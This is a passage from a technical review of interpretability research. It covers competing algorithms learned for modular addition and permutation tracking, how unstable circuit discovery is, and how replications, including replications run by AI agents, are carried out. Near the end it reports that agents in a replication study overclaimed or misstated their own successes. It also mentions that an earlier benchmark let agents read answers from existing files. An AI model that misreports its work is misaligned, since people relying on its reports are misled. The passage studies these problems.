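The other measure counts holes in the shape that the points form. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, has two independent loops and encloses a hollow space. The Clock's angle sums would form a circle, the Pizza's vector sums a disc, and the uncombined pairs of points a torus. Across 100 seeds for each kind of network, the points in the first layer usually formed a disc in both kinds of transformer and in the adding network, but a torus in the side-by-side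 network. Later layers and the outputs formed discs or circles. The discs in the outputs may be measurement errors, since small holes are hard to detect with this method. In every case that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked by hand, the apparent disc was a circle with a small hole.

This is good evidence that the transformers with normal attention rarely add angles before their first ReLU layer. It doesn't necessarily contradict Nanda and colleagues, who found the products in the neurons' activity after ReLU, because applying ReLU to a sum can create products.

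The theorem rules out the Clock only because it assumes the simple model, which already excludes products. Its relevance therefore depends on how well the neurons fit that model. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few neurons in the normal-attention networks also contained a term that depends on *a* + *b*, as the Clock requires. The theorem also gives an exact disc only if the phases are perfectly aligned, but they were somewhat scattered in both kinds of transformer.

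The statistics don't clearly support the claim that the two kinds of transformer are the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared network types using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that is zero if they are identical. Values are comparable only within a column:

| Types compared | Strongest input pair | Gradient symmetry | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and normal attention | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
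| Adding and constant attention | 0.10 | 1.27 | 0.75 |
| Adding and normal attention | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Adding and side by side | 0.29 | 1.35 | 1.25 |

The two kinds of transformer are close in the first column. In the second, their distance is more than half the largest value, and the paper's table labels it a "very strong difference". The two kinds differ on average on both of Zhong and colleagues' measures, but individual networks overlap, so neither measure can reliably classify a single network. The paper is also inconsistent about vector addition. The main text describes the first layer of both transformers as a vector-addition disc, while an appendix describes them as "far from vector addition" on the basis of the larger distances.

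It is unclear how many networks these comparisons used. The main text describes 703 trained networks across the four types, but two appendices give 703 of each type, or 2,812 in total. If the main text is right and the types were equally common, there were about 176 of each. Either number is large enough to estimate an average, but the difference matters for rare outcomes. If none of 703 networks were a Clock, the true share of Clocks would probably be below 0.4%, compared with below 1.7% if there were only 176 networks. The published comparison can't establish either upper limit because it pools neurons from many networks. If 5% of the pooled neurons were unaligned, every network might have a few unaligned neurons, or one network in twenty might work differently.

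The training conditions also differed. Zhong and colleagues trained on 80% of the pairs with strong weight decay. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained on 90% with a much weaker weight penalty, and used a different learning rate and penalty for each kind of transformer. Since the original claim was that settings decide which procedure appears, new networks with other settings can't fully test it. The downloaded networks test it more directly, but there were only two. All the experiments used modular addition with a modulus of 59, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions apply only to that task.

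Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and count even the side-by-side network as an example of universality, because its first layer forms a torus, a disc is a flattened torus, and all the networks eventually turn a torus into a circle. But modular addition on circles requires turning two angles into one, so at that level of description, almost any network that places the numbers on circles and answers correctly would count as the same.

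Zhong and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. The Clock and the Pizza are plausibly two ends of a range, with most transformers closer to the Pizza than Zhong and colleagues thought. A good way to test this would be to train several hundred networks with the original settings, repeat on each the experiment that leaves only one circle, and record its accuracy on nearly opposite pairs. Networks that add vectors should fail on those pairs, unlike networks that add angles.

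### Two ways to track permutations

Both versions of modular addition answer every question correctly, so the choice between them does not affect accuracy. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied a task where the choice of algorithm does affect accuracy. They gave language models sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects and trained them to predict the objects' arrangement after each step. Most of the models started from Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on text.

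The trained models fell into two groups. One group appeared to use an associative algorithm, which combines neighbouring permutations in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on:

*a*₀*a*₁*a*₂*a*₃ = (*a*₀*a*₁)(*a*₂*a*₃)

Each layer doubles the length of the stretch the model has combined, so seven layers are enough for 100 permutations. The other group seemed to work out parity first, meaning whether the whole sequence amounts to an odd or even number of swaps. With three objects, knowing the parity narrows the six possible arrangements to three. These models then found the rest of the answer by combining stretches much as the first group did.

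To distinguish the groups, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the parity from each layer. They found it in early layers of the parity models, but only in the last layer or not at all in the associative models. They also changed the first permutation in a sequence, then restored part of the model's original internal activity and checked whether the original answer returned. In the parity models, restoring activity in some of the middle layers brought back part of the answer but not its parity. For every model, the classifiers and the interventions indicated the same group.

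The parity models also had attention heads that focused on odd permutations. In a parity model for three objects, the clearest such head gave odd permutations more attention at 90.1% of the sequence lengths tested. The highest-scoring head in an associative model did so at 3.3%.

Li and colleagues caution that a model may show the signs an algorithm predicts without using that algorithm. They also leave the second stage of the parity algorithm vague because different runs seemed to carry it out differently. With three objects, the parity models grouped the six arrangements into three pairs, each with one odd and one even member, but the pairs varied from model to model. Two runs in the parity group may therefore still differ in the details of their computation.

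Which group a model ended up in depended partly on chance. Changing only the order of the training data could switch it. Li and colleagues used up to 12 data orders, and section 5.2 of the paper describes the resulting shares in words and charts:

| Model family | Already trained on text | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Split "roughly evenly" | Split "roughly evenly" |
| Pythia | Mostly associative | Mostly parity |

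Model size made little difference. These shares are based on how well each model handled different sequence lengths early in training, after 10,000 steps, rather than on the full set of internal tests. The paper gives an exact count for one other experiment, which trained GPT-2 models on short sequences first and then on longer ones. Two of the five runs learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity one. The 95% interval for the associative share is 12% to 77%, so five runs are too few to tell whether starting with short sequences affects which algorithm a model learns.

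Both types of model were accurate up to roughly the length of their training sequences and then got rapidly worse, but the associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity models did. Beyond a certain length, the parity models still got the parity right but not the arrangement. In the experiment with five GPT-2 runs, all the models had perfect accuracy after training on sequences of 25 permutations. When Li and colleagues moved on to sequences of 50, only the two associative models could already handle the extra length. An accuracy test limited to 25 permutations would have shown no difference between the two groups.

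Initial training could also influence which algorithm a model learned. When Li and colleagues first trained models to predict only the parity, the models consistently learned the parity algorithm, including Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Models first trained to predict the next item in sequences with statistical patterns learned the associative algorithm, while initial training on random sequences had no effect. These experiments support claims about which algorithm follows a given kind of training, but they count against the claim that all runs learn the same one.

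Both groups combine stretches of the sequence in a similar way, so they would count as the same under a sufficiently abstract description, even though they handle long sequences differently. For a task with inputs of any length, a useful description should be detailed enough to predict which unfamiliar inputs a network will get right. This criterion can't be used for modular addition, because researchers can test every input and the Clock and the Pizza both give correct answers.

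*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) compares runs by trying to translate each trained network into a program in RASP, a small language whose commands correspond to the operations of a transformer. The experimenters trained ten networks on each of several tasks. Where the translation worked, the programs tended to be similar across seeds, and four of eight tasks had fewer distinct programs than distinct wiring patterns. But the seed also affected whether a network handled longer inputs, and so whether it could be translated. The similarity therefore applies only to the networks that the method could translate, which may be more alike than the rest.

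### Tests for a shared algorithm

Networks tend to look different when they are compared part by part. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) examined ten training runs of Pythia-160M on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people received something. All ten were 91% to 99% accurate, but they differed in how many attention heads were needed to carry the answer. Two runs needed one head, four needed two, three needed three, and in the last run the smallest set the search found had five.

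Other researchers compare the information a computation contains, regardless of where in the network it happens. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that two networks have the same features if rotating one network's internal activity aligns it with the other's. Schiffman found a similar match in three small transformers that predicted a random process with four states. Their weights were almost unrelated, and the parts of their activity that mattered pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. But after a suitable change of coordinates, the activity in those parts had a correlation of about 0.99.

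In March 2026, Sun and Toneva proposed a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without knowing what the algorithm is. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so the test generates examples by altering components of a network that don't affect its behaviour on the task. The resulting variants should still use the same algorithm.

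The test then asks whether a network is more similar to its own variant than to the other network. It measures similarity by how well a linear transformation can turn one network's internal activity into the other's. Each round makes this comparison twice, once from each network's side. If *s* is the number of times the variant was closer in *n* rounds, the result is

congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

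If the networks share an algorithm, the variant should be closer about half the time, so in 100 rounds *s* would be about 100 and the congruity about 1. If the algorithms differ, the variant should nearly always be closer, so *s* would approach 200 and the congruity 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this test on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for it in RASP, four that sort the list and two that count, and created 100 networks for each. Congruity was high for networks with the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The test can therefore detect partial similarity as well as a complete match.

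They also applied it to language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, which earlier studies had found to use different circuits to identify the recipient in a sentence. Average congruity was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. The agreement with earlier work is encouraging, but two pairs of models from different families had unexpectedly high scores.

The calibration used variants made from hand-written networks. Separate training runs may differ in ways that these variants don't, even if the runs use the same algorithm. Researchers also have to know which components are irrelevant before generating variants, so they still need to find the circuit. The similarity measure allows only linear transformations. Sun and Toneva chose it because it is easier to compute, and they acknowledge that more complicated representations may need a broader measure.

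That choice matters for modular addition. Nanda and colleagues found the same algorithm in all five of their networks, but the networks mostly use different frequencies. Over the full set of inputs, waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, so no linear transformation can turn one into another. The test would therefore probably classify the networks' algorithms as different.

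## How far the analysis method itself can mislead

Researchers can reach different conclusions about the same network with the same weights. One cause is an unstable analysis method, which gives a different answer after a small change in its data or settings. Another is a method so flexible that it could find the proposed algorithm in almost any network. Most of the evidence comes from language models, and only some of it carries over to small networks trained on one task.

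### How automated circuit discovery works

Automated circuit discovery treats a network as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads, and each edge carries one component's output to another. A typical search has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of inputs, one clean and one corrupted, that call for different answers. "The book on the table" needs a singular verb and "The books on the table" a plural one.
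2. Run the network on the clean input, but give one edge the value it would have carried on the corrupted input. Record how much the output changes, and repeat this for every edge.
3. Average each edge's effect over all the pairs.
4. Keep the edges with the largest effects as the circuit, and check how often they reproduce the full network's answers when all the other edges carry corrupted values.

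Step 2 is a causal intervention, and doing it exactly requires a separate run for every edge and every pair. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. Another common method tries removing edges one at a time and leaves out each one whose removal barely changes the output. If either of two edges is enough for the right answer, this method can remove one but not both, and which one stays may depend on a tiny difference in the data.

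To compare two circuits, researchers usually calculate the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

J(E₁, E₂) = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

If one circuit consists of edges 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the other of edges 2, 3, 4 and 5, they share three of the five distinct edges, so the index is 0.6. For circuits of equal size, an index of 0.8 means that each contains 89% of the other's edges. Circuits of different sizes can't reach an index of 1, even if one lies entirely inside the other. For example, the index for a circuit of 10 edges inside one of 28 is only 0.36.

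### Different circuits from the same network

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly searched for circuits in three language models: GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The models had to identify the recipient in a sentence, make a verb agree with its subject, or name a later year than the one in the prompt. In one experiment, the researchers created 100 datasets by drawing examples from the original data with replacement, so that some appeared several times and others not at all. In other experiments they generated new datasets or reworded the prompts. These are the averages over models and tasks:

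| What changed | Overlap between circuits | Answers that differed from the full network's |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled examples | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Reworded prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Méloux and colleagues suggest that changing the prompts affects the general mechanism less than sampling noise affects the individual edges. But new datasets contain sampling noise too, so their higher overlap probably has another cause, such as a difference in dataset size. The last row omits verb agreement because the researchers didn't reword those prompts.

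Some of the instability comes from the network. When Méloux and colleagues calculated exact effects in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect typically varied between inputs by about half its average size. With gradient estimates, the variation often exceeded the average. Because only the top-scoring edges are kept, small score differences then produce different circuits.

Settings also affected which circuit the search found. In one Llama model, changing how the search combined scores and corrupted the inputs reduced the overlap on the year task to 0.086. This is less extreme than it sounds, because the circuits had 10 and 28 edges and shared three. Even so, they matched the full network about equally well, differing from it on 20% and 19% of inputs. On the recipient task, the lowest overlap was 0.071, or one shared edge between circuits of nine and six edges. But every circuit for that task differed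 from the full network on at least 69% of inputs, so none explained the model's behaviour well.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. The average in their own experiment was well below this. A circuit that meets the standard may still be a poor explanation. On verb agreement, the Llama circuits overlapped by 0.53 or more with a typical circuit under every setting, yet they differed from the full network on about three-quarters of inputs.

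### Measurement error and real differences

Two replies appeared in June 2026. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates three kinds of variation and concludes that only one is a serious obstacle.

They attribute part of the variation between resampled datasets to a flaw in the scoring. The usual gradient method moves the input from corrupted to clean in equal steps and gives the gradient at each step the same weight. Suppose an edge's value rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first step and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, and the output responds at a rate of 2 in the first step and 0 in the second. The edge contributes 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, but equal weights give (2 + 0)/2 = 1. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each gradient by the actual change in the edge's value:

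score = Σₖ gradientₖ × (*a*ₖ₊₁ − *a*ₖ)

where *a*ₖ is the edge's value at step *k*. They proved that this score ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches, and that the older one may not. In four language models, circuits from different samples of 1,000 examples overlapped at least as much with the new score as with the old one, and often more. Each comparison used only four samples, but the result suggests that better measurement can remove some of the instability.

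Variation between prompt wordings is harder to remove. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement examples in GPT-2 small, and the circuits fell into two groups depending on the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups, so averaging over all the templates would have blended the two. Since a task can be worded in countless ways, they argue that a complete circuit for it may be impossible to find.

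The third kind concerns how well a circuit seems to work on individual examples. A common measure is

unfaithfulness = |1 − *Q*_circuit/*Q*_network|

where each *Q* is the change in output between the corrupted and the clean input. If the full network's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.11, the unfaithfulness is 10, although the two differ by only 0.10. If the changes are 0.8 and 0.6, the unfaithfulness is 0.25, although the gap is twice as large. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores mostly came from examples where the full network's output hardly changed. They consider this variation largely benign, because dividing by a very small number exaggerates the gap.

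### Different circuits that do the same job

The other reply, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), questions whether different circuits mean different mechanisms. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, for example producing D after A B C D … A B C. The researchers divided the vocabulary into four bands, from rare to common, and added a fifth condition that mixed them. They searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of five Pythia language models, which gave 75 circuits.

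In the largest model, circuits from different conditions had an average overlap of only 0.37, and circuits from repeated searches under the same condition overlapped only slightly more, at 0.39. But when circuits were tested on data from another search under the same condition, their accuracy stayed within 2% of its original level. Edges that appeared in only one condition improved accuracy in the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as in their own condition. In every model except the smallest, edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to reach about 99% of the full circuits' accuracy.

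In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits.

To show that their tests could detect two mechanisms, researchers trained ten small transformers from scratch on a task with two rules. One cue meant the network should copy a word from the prompt, and another meant it should ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. In six networks, ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules and 0.141 for random circuits of the same sizes. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

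The two rules in this experiment give different answers to the same question, so a circuit for one was bound to fail at the other. The harder case, which matters most for claims about algorithms, is two algorithms that always give the same answers, such as an adder and a lookup table for addition modulo 5. Tests of this kind cannot distinguish them. Stronger evidence for a single mechanism in the Pythia models is that most of the circuits share a core that accounts for nearly all of their performance.

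The reply also weakens the argument about sentence templates, which relies mainly on low overlap. Wu and colleagues do report one example where a circuit found with one sentence pushed the verb in another sentence the wrong way. Testing each template's circuits on all the other templates would show whether this is typical.

### Circuit discovery in small networks

Variation from resampling largely disappears if researchers can use every input. For addition modulo 113, they can average an edge's effect over all input pairs, and the network is small enough for them to calculate each effect exactly. The result still depends on how they corrupt the inputs and how many edges they keep.

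Even a small task can contain distinct kinds of input. A network trained on addition might use different components for sums with and without a carry, and a circuit found by averaging over random sums would mostly reflect the more common kind. Searching for a circuit separately on each kind would reveal the difference.

An overlap of 0.8 is an unsuitable standard for very small networks. If two circuits each contain a random share *p* of the edges, their expected overlap is roughly *p*/(2 − *p*). This is 0.05 when each circuit has 10% of the edges but 0.82 when each has 90%, so two unrelated circuits of that size would pass. A one-layer transformer has few edges between components, and a circuit may need most of them. Researchers should therefore compare the overlap with that of random circuits of the same sizes, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did. The index also works only within one network,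 because separately trained networks can have their hidden units in a different order.

Small networks can also contain many equally good circuits, as Méloux and colleagues showed in their earlier study of networks that learn logical functions. One network had two hidden layers of three units and had learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. It contained 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly, and each circuit's units could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways on average. When the researchers widened the layers from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

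Training on more functions at once, up to four, reduced these numbers. A function of two yes-or-no inputs has only four cases, which rule out few explanations. Addition modulo 113 has thousands, which probably rule out more, but a network that learns it is too large for anyone to list all its circuits.

### Mappings that supply the algorithm

Researchers often train the map from a network's internal values to an algorithm's variables so that interventions on the network have the effects the algorithm predicts. The usual score is the share of interventions after which the network gives the predicted answer.

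*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that almost any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the same task if any invertible map is allowed. The proof assumes that the network solves the task, that the possible inputs can be listed, and that different inputs produce different internal states. Every layer must also have states that lead to each possible answer, and the network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

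The lookup table for addition modulo 5 shows how this can happen. Suppose it has a different internal state for each of the 25 input pairs. A flexible map can label the state for 3 + 4 as 7. When a researcher changes the label to 6, the map can switch the table to the state for 2 + 4. The answer then changes from 2 to 1, as it would in an adder, even though only the map does any addition.

Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps. In one task, a small network received four lists of numbers and had to decide whether the first two were identical if and only if the last two were. With linear maps, the match between the trained network and an algorithm that makes these comparisons fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where in the network the comparisons were accessible. With flexible maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer.

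The most flexible maps also scored over 80% on a network with random weights. That was the best of five attempts, on a yes-or-no task where guessing would give about 50%. Flexible maps matched an algorithm for identifying the recipient in a sentence to untrained Pythia language models of every size tested, with perfect or nearly perfect scores. They could also match it to the two smallest models after training, although those models never learned the task.

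These maps don't always succeed. One proposed algorithm for the comparison task stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited size of their maps. In the sentence task, maps fitted with one set of names did badly on sentences with other names, so they had probably memorized the inputs used to fit them.

Geiger and colleagues recount that philosophers encountered this problem long before neural networks. If every mapping counts, even an ordinary physical object can be said to implement almost any computation. They argue that the question of which mappings should be admissible is best explored through generalization and prediction. In one of their examples, a network must determine whether two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are equal. Two of its units compute ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), which have the same value only if the inputs match. The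 map just checks whether the units are equal, so most of the computation happens in the network.

Allowing only linear maps is a common safeguard, but it can be too weak or too strict. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps can learn part of the task themselves. The restriction can also hide a real similarity, and probably would if Sun and Toneva's test were used to compare modular-addition networks with different frequencies.

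### Controls for the analysis

These problems are a reason to run the same analysis where it ought to fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing each trained network with randomized versions of it. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found apparent responses to emotion because they had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. Many interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

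An untrained control should have the same architecture and go through the whole analysis, including training a new map. If an algorithm matches the trained network 95% of the time and untrained ones 80% of the time, only the 15-point difference is evidence that training produced the algorithm.

Untrained networks may be too weak a baseline, because they don't solve the task. For a small task, researchers can also train a network on the same inputs with randomly reassigned answers, which it has to memorize because there is no rule to learn. If an analysis finds modular addition in that network, the rule comes from the analysis, as it did with the filter that made a pure memorizer appear to add perfectly.

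Networks that have learned a different task are another useful control. *PhysSAE* (2026) examines small networks that each learned to solve one equation from physics. For most equations, the comparison group was five untrained networks and 15 that had learned other equations. A result counted only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of this group. With 20 networks, that threshold depends almost entirely on the two highest scores, so a larger group would make it more reliable. The interventions on permutation networks failed this kind of control, because networks without useful cosets responded in the same way.

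Shuffling the data is often too weak a control. In *PhysSAE*, shuffling a physical quantity across points in space and time destroyed its smoothness, so every quantity easily passed the test. Shuffling the numbers in modular addition would similarly destroy any wave pattern. Both the Clock and Pizza algorithms would pass that test, so it couldn't show how the network uses its waves.

Researchers can also keep the network and change the algorithm, fitting the same kind of map to a rival that gives the same answers through different intermediate values. If the rival matches the network equally well, the test doesn't favour the original algorithm. The two algorithms must conflict, however. In the comparison task, for example, an algorithm that stores only whether the first two lists match will pass whenever one that stores both comparisons does.

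The last safeguard is to limit the map before seeing the results and to test it on inputs not used to fit it. Compact proofs need no such limit, since a wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee. Trained maps are riskier on small tasks, because even a modest map can memorize 25 internal states. In modular addition, researchers could leave some numbers out entirely when fitting the map, then test it on pairs that contain them. A map that uses positions on a circle should still work for those numbers, but one that stores a label for each state would have no labels for them.

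## How replications are done and what they have found

A researcher repeating someone else's study can start from the original code, the original trained weights, or only the paper. The starting point limits which mistakes the replication can reveal.

### Forms of replication

| What the replicator does | Problems this can reveal | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the released code | Missing files, numbers that don't match the paper | Bugs in the code, a lucky seed |
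| Reanalyses the released weights | A mistaken interpretation, an unstable analysis | Other runs that learned something else |
| Retrains with new seeds | A result that needs a lucky run | Bugs, settings the paper doesn't mention |
| Writes new code from the paper | Bugs, settings the paper doesn't mention | Errors of reasoning that the replicator repeats |
| Changes the task or architecture | A claim that is too broad | An analysis that finds the same thing everywhere |

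Writing new code from the papers' text could have exposed the mismatch between text and code in the grid-cell studies, but rerunning the original code or retraining with new seeds would probably have produced grid cells again. *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, published in The Gradient, argues that if nobody can get a result without the authors' code, the paper may have failed to identify what made the method work. A bug in the code might even have improved the results.

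A failed reimplementation is harder to interpret than a failed rerun, because the replicator may have made a mistake. Madsen and Johansen's failures with the NALU did not rule this out.

Reanalysing released weights keeps the network fixed, so any disagreement must be about the analysis or the interpretation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used this approach to question whether a network that Zhong and colleagues had called a Clock really added angles. Retraining and then repeating the original analysis tests whether new networks give the same measurements, but any flaw in the original interpretation carries over.

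### A replication of the group-composition study

mapreader4 (2024), in *Replicating Toy Models of Universality*, repeated part of Chughtai and colleagues' study as a project for a course on AI safety. The replicator trained four networks to add modulo 113, each on its own random 40% of the pairs. As in the original study, each network had one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons.

In the matrix-multiplying algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues proposed, the matrices for addition modulo 113 are rotations. There are 56 such representations to choose from, one for each whole number *r* from 1 to 56, and each represents the number *n* as a rotation by *rn*/113 of a full circle. A further, trivial representation treats all numbers alike.

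mapreader4 made two kinds of measurement. One compared the network's scores with the traces that each representation predicts, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. The other measured how much of the variation in the network's input and output weights each representation could explain. In a random table of weights, the representations would explain roughly equal shares. In the trained networks, a few representations explained most of the variation, and each network used different ones.

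The replication counted three of the original study's five results as confirmed:

- All the networks use the matrix algorithm.
- The representations they learn vary between seeds.
- The number of representations also varies.

The other two results were that networks learn lower-dimensional representations first and have no strong preference for simple representations over complex ones. Addition modulo 113 can't be used to test either result, because all 56 rotations have matrices of the same size and none is simpler than the rest. Since 113 is prime, relabelling the numbers turns any one rotation into any other.

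The replication supports the second and third results, which directly describe the measurements. The first result is an interpretation and needed more evidence than the replication collected. Chughtai and colleagues' main evidence for multiplication came from the hidden neurons, which mapreader4 did not analyze for lack of time and skill. The replication therefore examined the two ends of the network but not the middle, where the multiplication would take place.

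Other algorithms would produce similar measurements at the network's input and output. For each circle, the Pizza algorithm's scores equal the Clock algorithm's multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|. Over all input pairs, this factor has a mean of about 2/π and a root mean square of about 1/√2. The cosine similarity between the two sets of scores is the ratio of these numbers, 0.90. A high similarity to the predicted traces is therefore little evidence that a network performs multiplication.

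Stander and colleagues had already reproduced both kinds of measurement on permutation networks and still rejected the matrix explanation. Reproducing a measurement confirms its explanation only if the measurement would have come out differently had the explanation been wrong.

That rejection concerns permutations. Researchers still disagree about whether networks multiply when they add modulo 113 (the argument about Clocks and Pizzas), so mapreader4 may still be right about the four networks. Four matching networks are also too few to support a claim about all networks, since that result is compatible with a different algorithm arising in up to 53% of runs.

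### The public replication of modular addition

Nanda's *Paper Replication Walkthrough* includes three videos of two people coding a replication of the modular addition study, along with their code. They train a new network, reverse-engineer its algorithm from the weights and activity, and follow how the algorithm develops during training. The network shows grokking, meaning it first memorizes the training examples and only much later begins to answer other examples correctly.

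The two people are Nanda and Jess Smith, who both co-wrote the original paper. The code and the network are new, which makes it somewhat less likely that the original result came from a bug or a lucky run. But Nanda and Smith already know which settings work and can fill any gap in the paper from memory, so their success doesn't show that the paper includes everything needed to replicate it. They also follow the original analysis, so they would be unlikely to notice if it identified the wrong algorithm. The videos are teaching material, and their main value for replication is that outsiders can see and rerun each step.

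The study in which Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza was a more independent test, although they didn't present it as a replication.

### The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge

Most replications of learned algorithms happen because someone takes an interest. The largest organised alternative in machine learning is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Joelle Pineau started in 2018. In its early years, participants picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported what happened, often as part of a university course. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), the organisers came to think that the best entries tested a paper's specific claims in new settings and found where they stopped holding, rather than only judging whether the paper was reproducible. They also say that a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a confirmation.

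In 2026 the challenge became an official track of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Papers must first pass review at a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. MLRC (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, due for presentation in Sydney on December 10. At least four concern interpretability. Two of these, by separate teams, re-examine the same work on bilinear networks, so readers can see whether the teams agree. Bilinear networks multiply pairs of weighted sums instead of using ReLU, which makes it easier to read a computation from the weights.

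None of the 16 titles refers to learned arithmetic or permutation composition. This is partly because NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) restricts the track to claims published since 2025, which excludes the original papers on the NALU, the Neural GPU and the Clock.

### AI agents that reproduce papers

AI agents can now attempt more replications than any group of volunteers could. How well they do depends mostly on what they start with.

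AI agents can now almost always rerun code that is known to work. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 39 such tasks from computer science, medicine and social science. The best agent completed all of them, and the next four completed 97.4%. The researchers had first corrected an older version of the test, in which 20 tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing file.

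Agents do much worse when they have to train a network or write the code. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and chose in advance one number from each paper for the agents to reproduce. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers with released code, data and trained weights. The best rate was 27% without the weights and 15% without the code. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort in which a human researcher reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the authors' code, though the papers and conditions were different.

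These rates understate what agents can do, because the study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. But in *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading agent set-ups on 93 tasks from 12 areas of science and found a similar gap between partial and complete success. The best earned 59% of the available credit but fully reproduced only 14% of tasks. Training agents specifically for replication seems to help. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model that did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks not used in its training.

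Reproducing one number is a poor test of a result that varies between seeds. In 76 of the 400 runs in *RECLAIM*, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a number outside the permitted range, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the agent or chance was responsible. If a network learns to add long numbers in half of all runs, a perfect replicator who trains it once will fail half the time. To test such a result, the agent would have to train many networks and compare success rates.

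Agents' own reports of success are also unreliable. The agents claimed 128 successes, but a separate model that checked their logs confirmed 73. Agents both overcounted and undercounted. One claimed 43 successes but had 10, and another claimed 19 but had 27.

An agent can compare a paper with its code without rerunning the experiments. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues did this for 100 randomly chosen papers in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. The agent found code for 87 of them, but could locate the code behind every result it traced in only 8. Many of the 609 discrepancies it reported were differences between what the paper described and what the code did, the same kind of mismatch that affected the grid-cell studies. Researchers who checked 120 of the findings judged only 1.7% incorrect.

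The largest exercise so far took place in July and August 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine learning models and data, invited people to use their AI agents to test papers from the ICML conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. All the claims held up in 266 papers. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

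Some of these conflicts came from the choice of test inputs. In an informal count, someone replying to a post by ProCreations, who came second in the challenge, found 405 claims that the judge had marked as verified for one participant and false for another. One was a mathematical claim about a quantity α. ProCreations found that it failed at α = 2/3, the end of the range the claim covers. Another participant found that it held at four values up to 0.5 and attributed a failure near the end of the range to slow convergence. The example resembles the Neural GPU's failures on long carries.

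### Whether agents check explanations

Most of these tests check whether a published number or claim can be reproduced. When a paper claims that a network learned a particular algorithm, an agent could reproduce every accuracy figure and ablation without showing whether that explanation is right.

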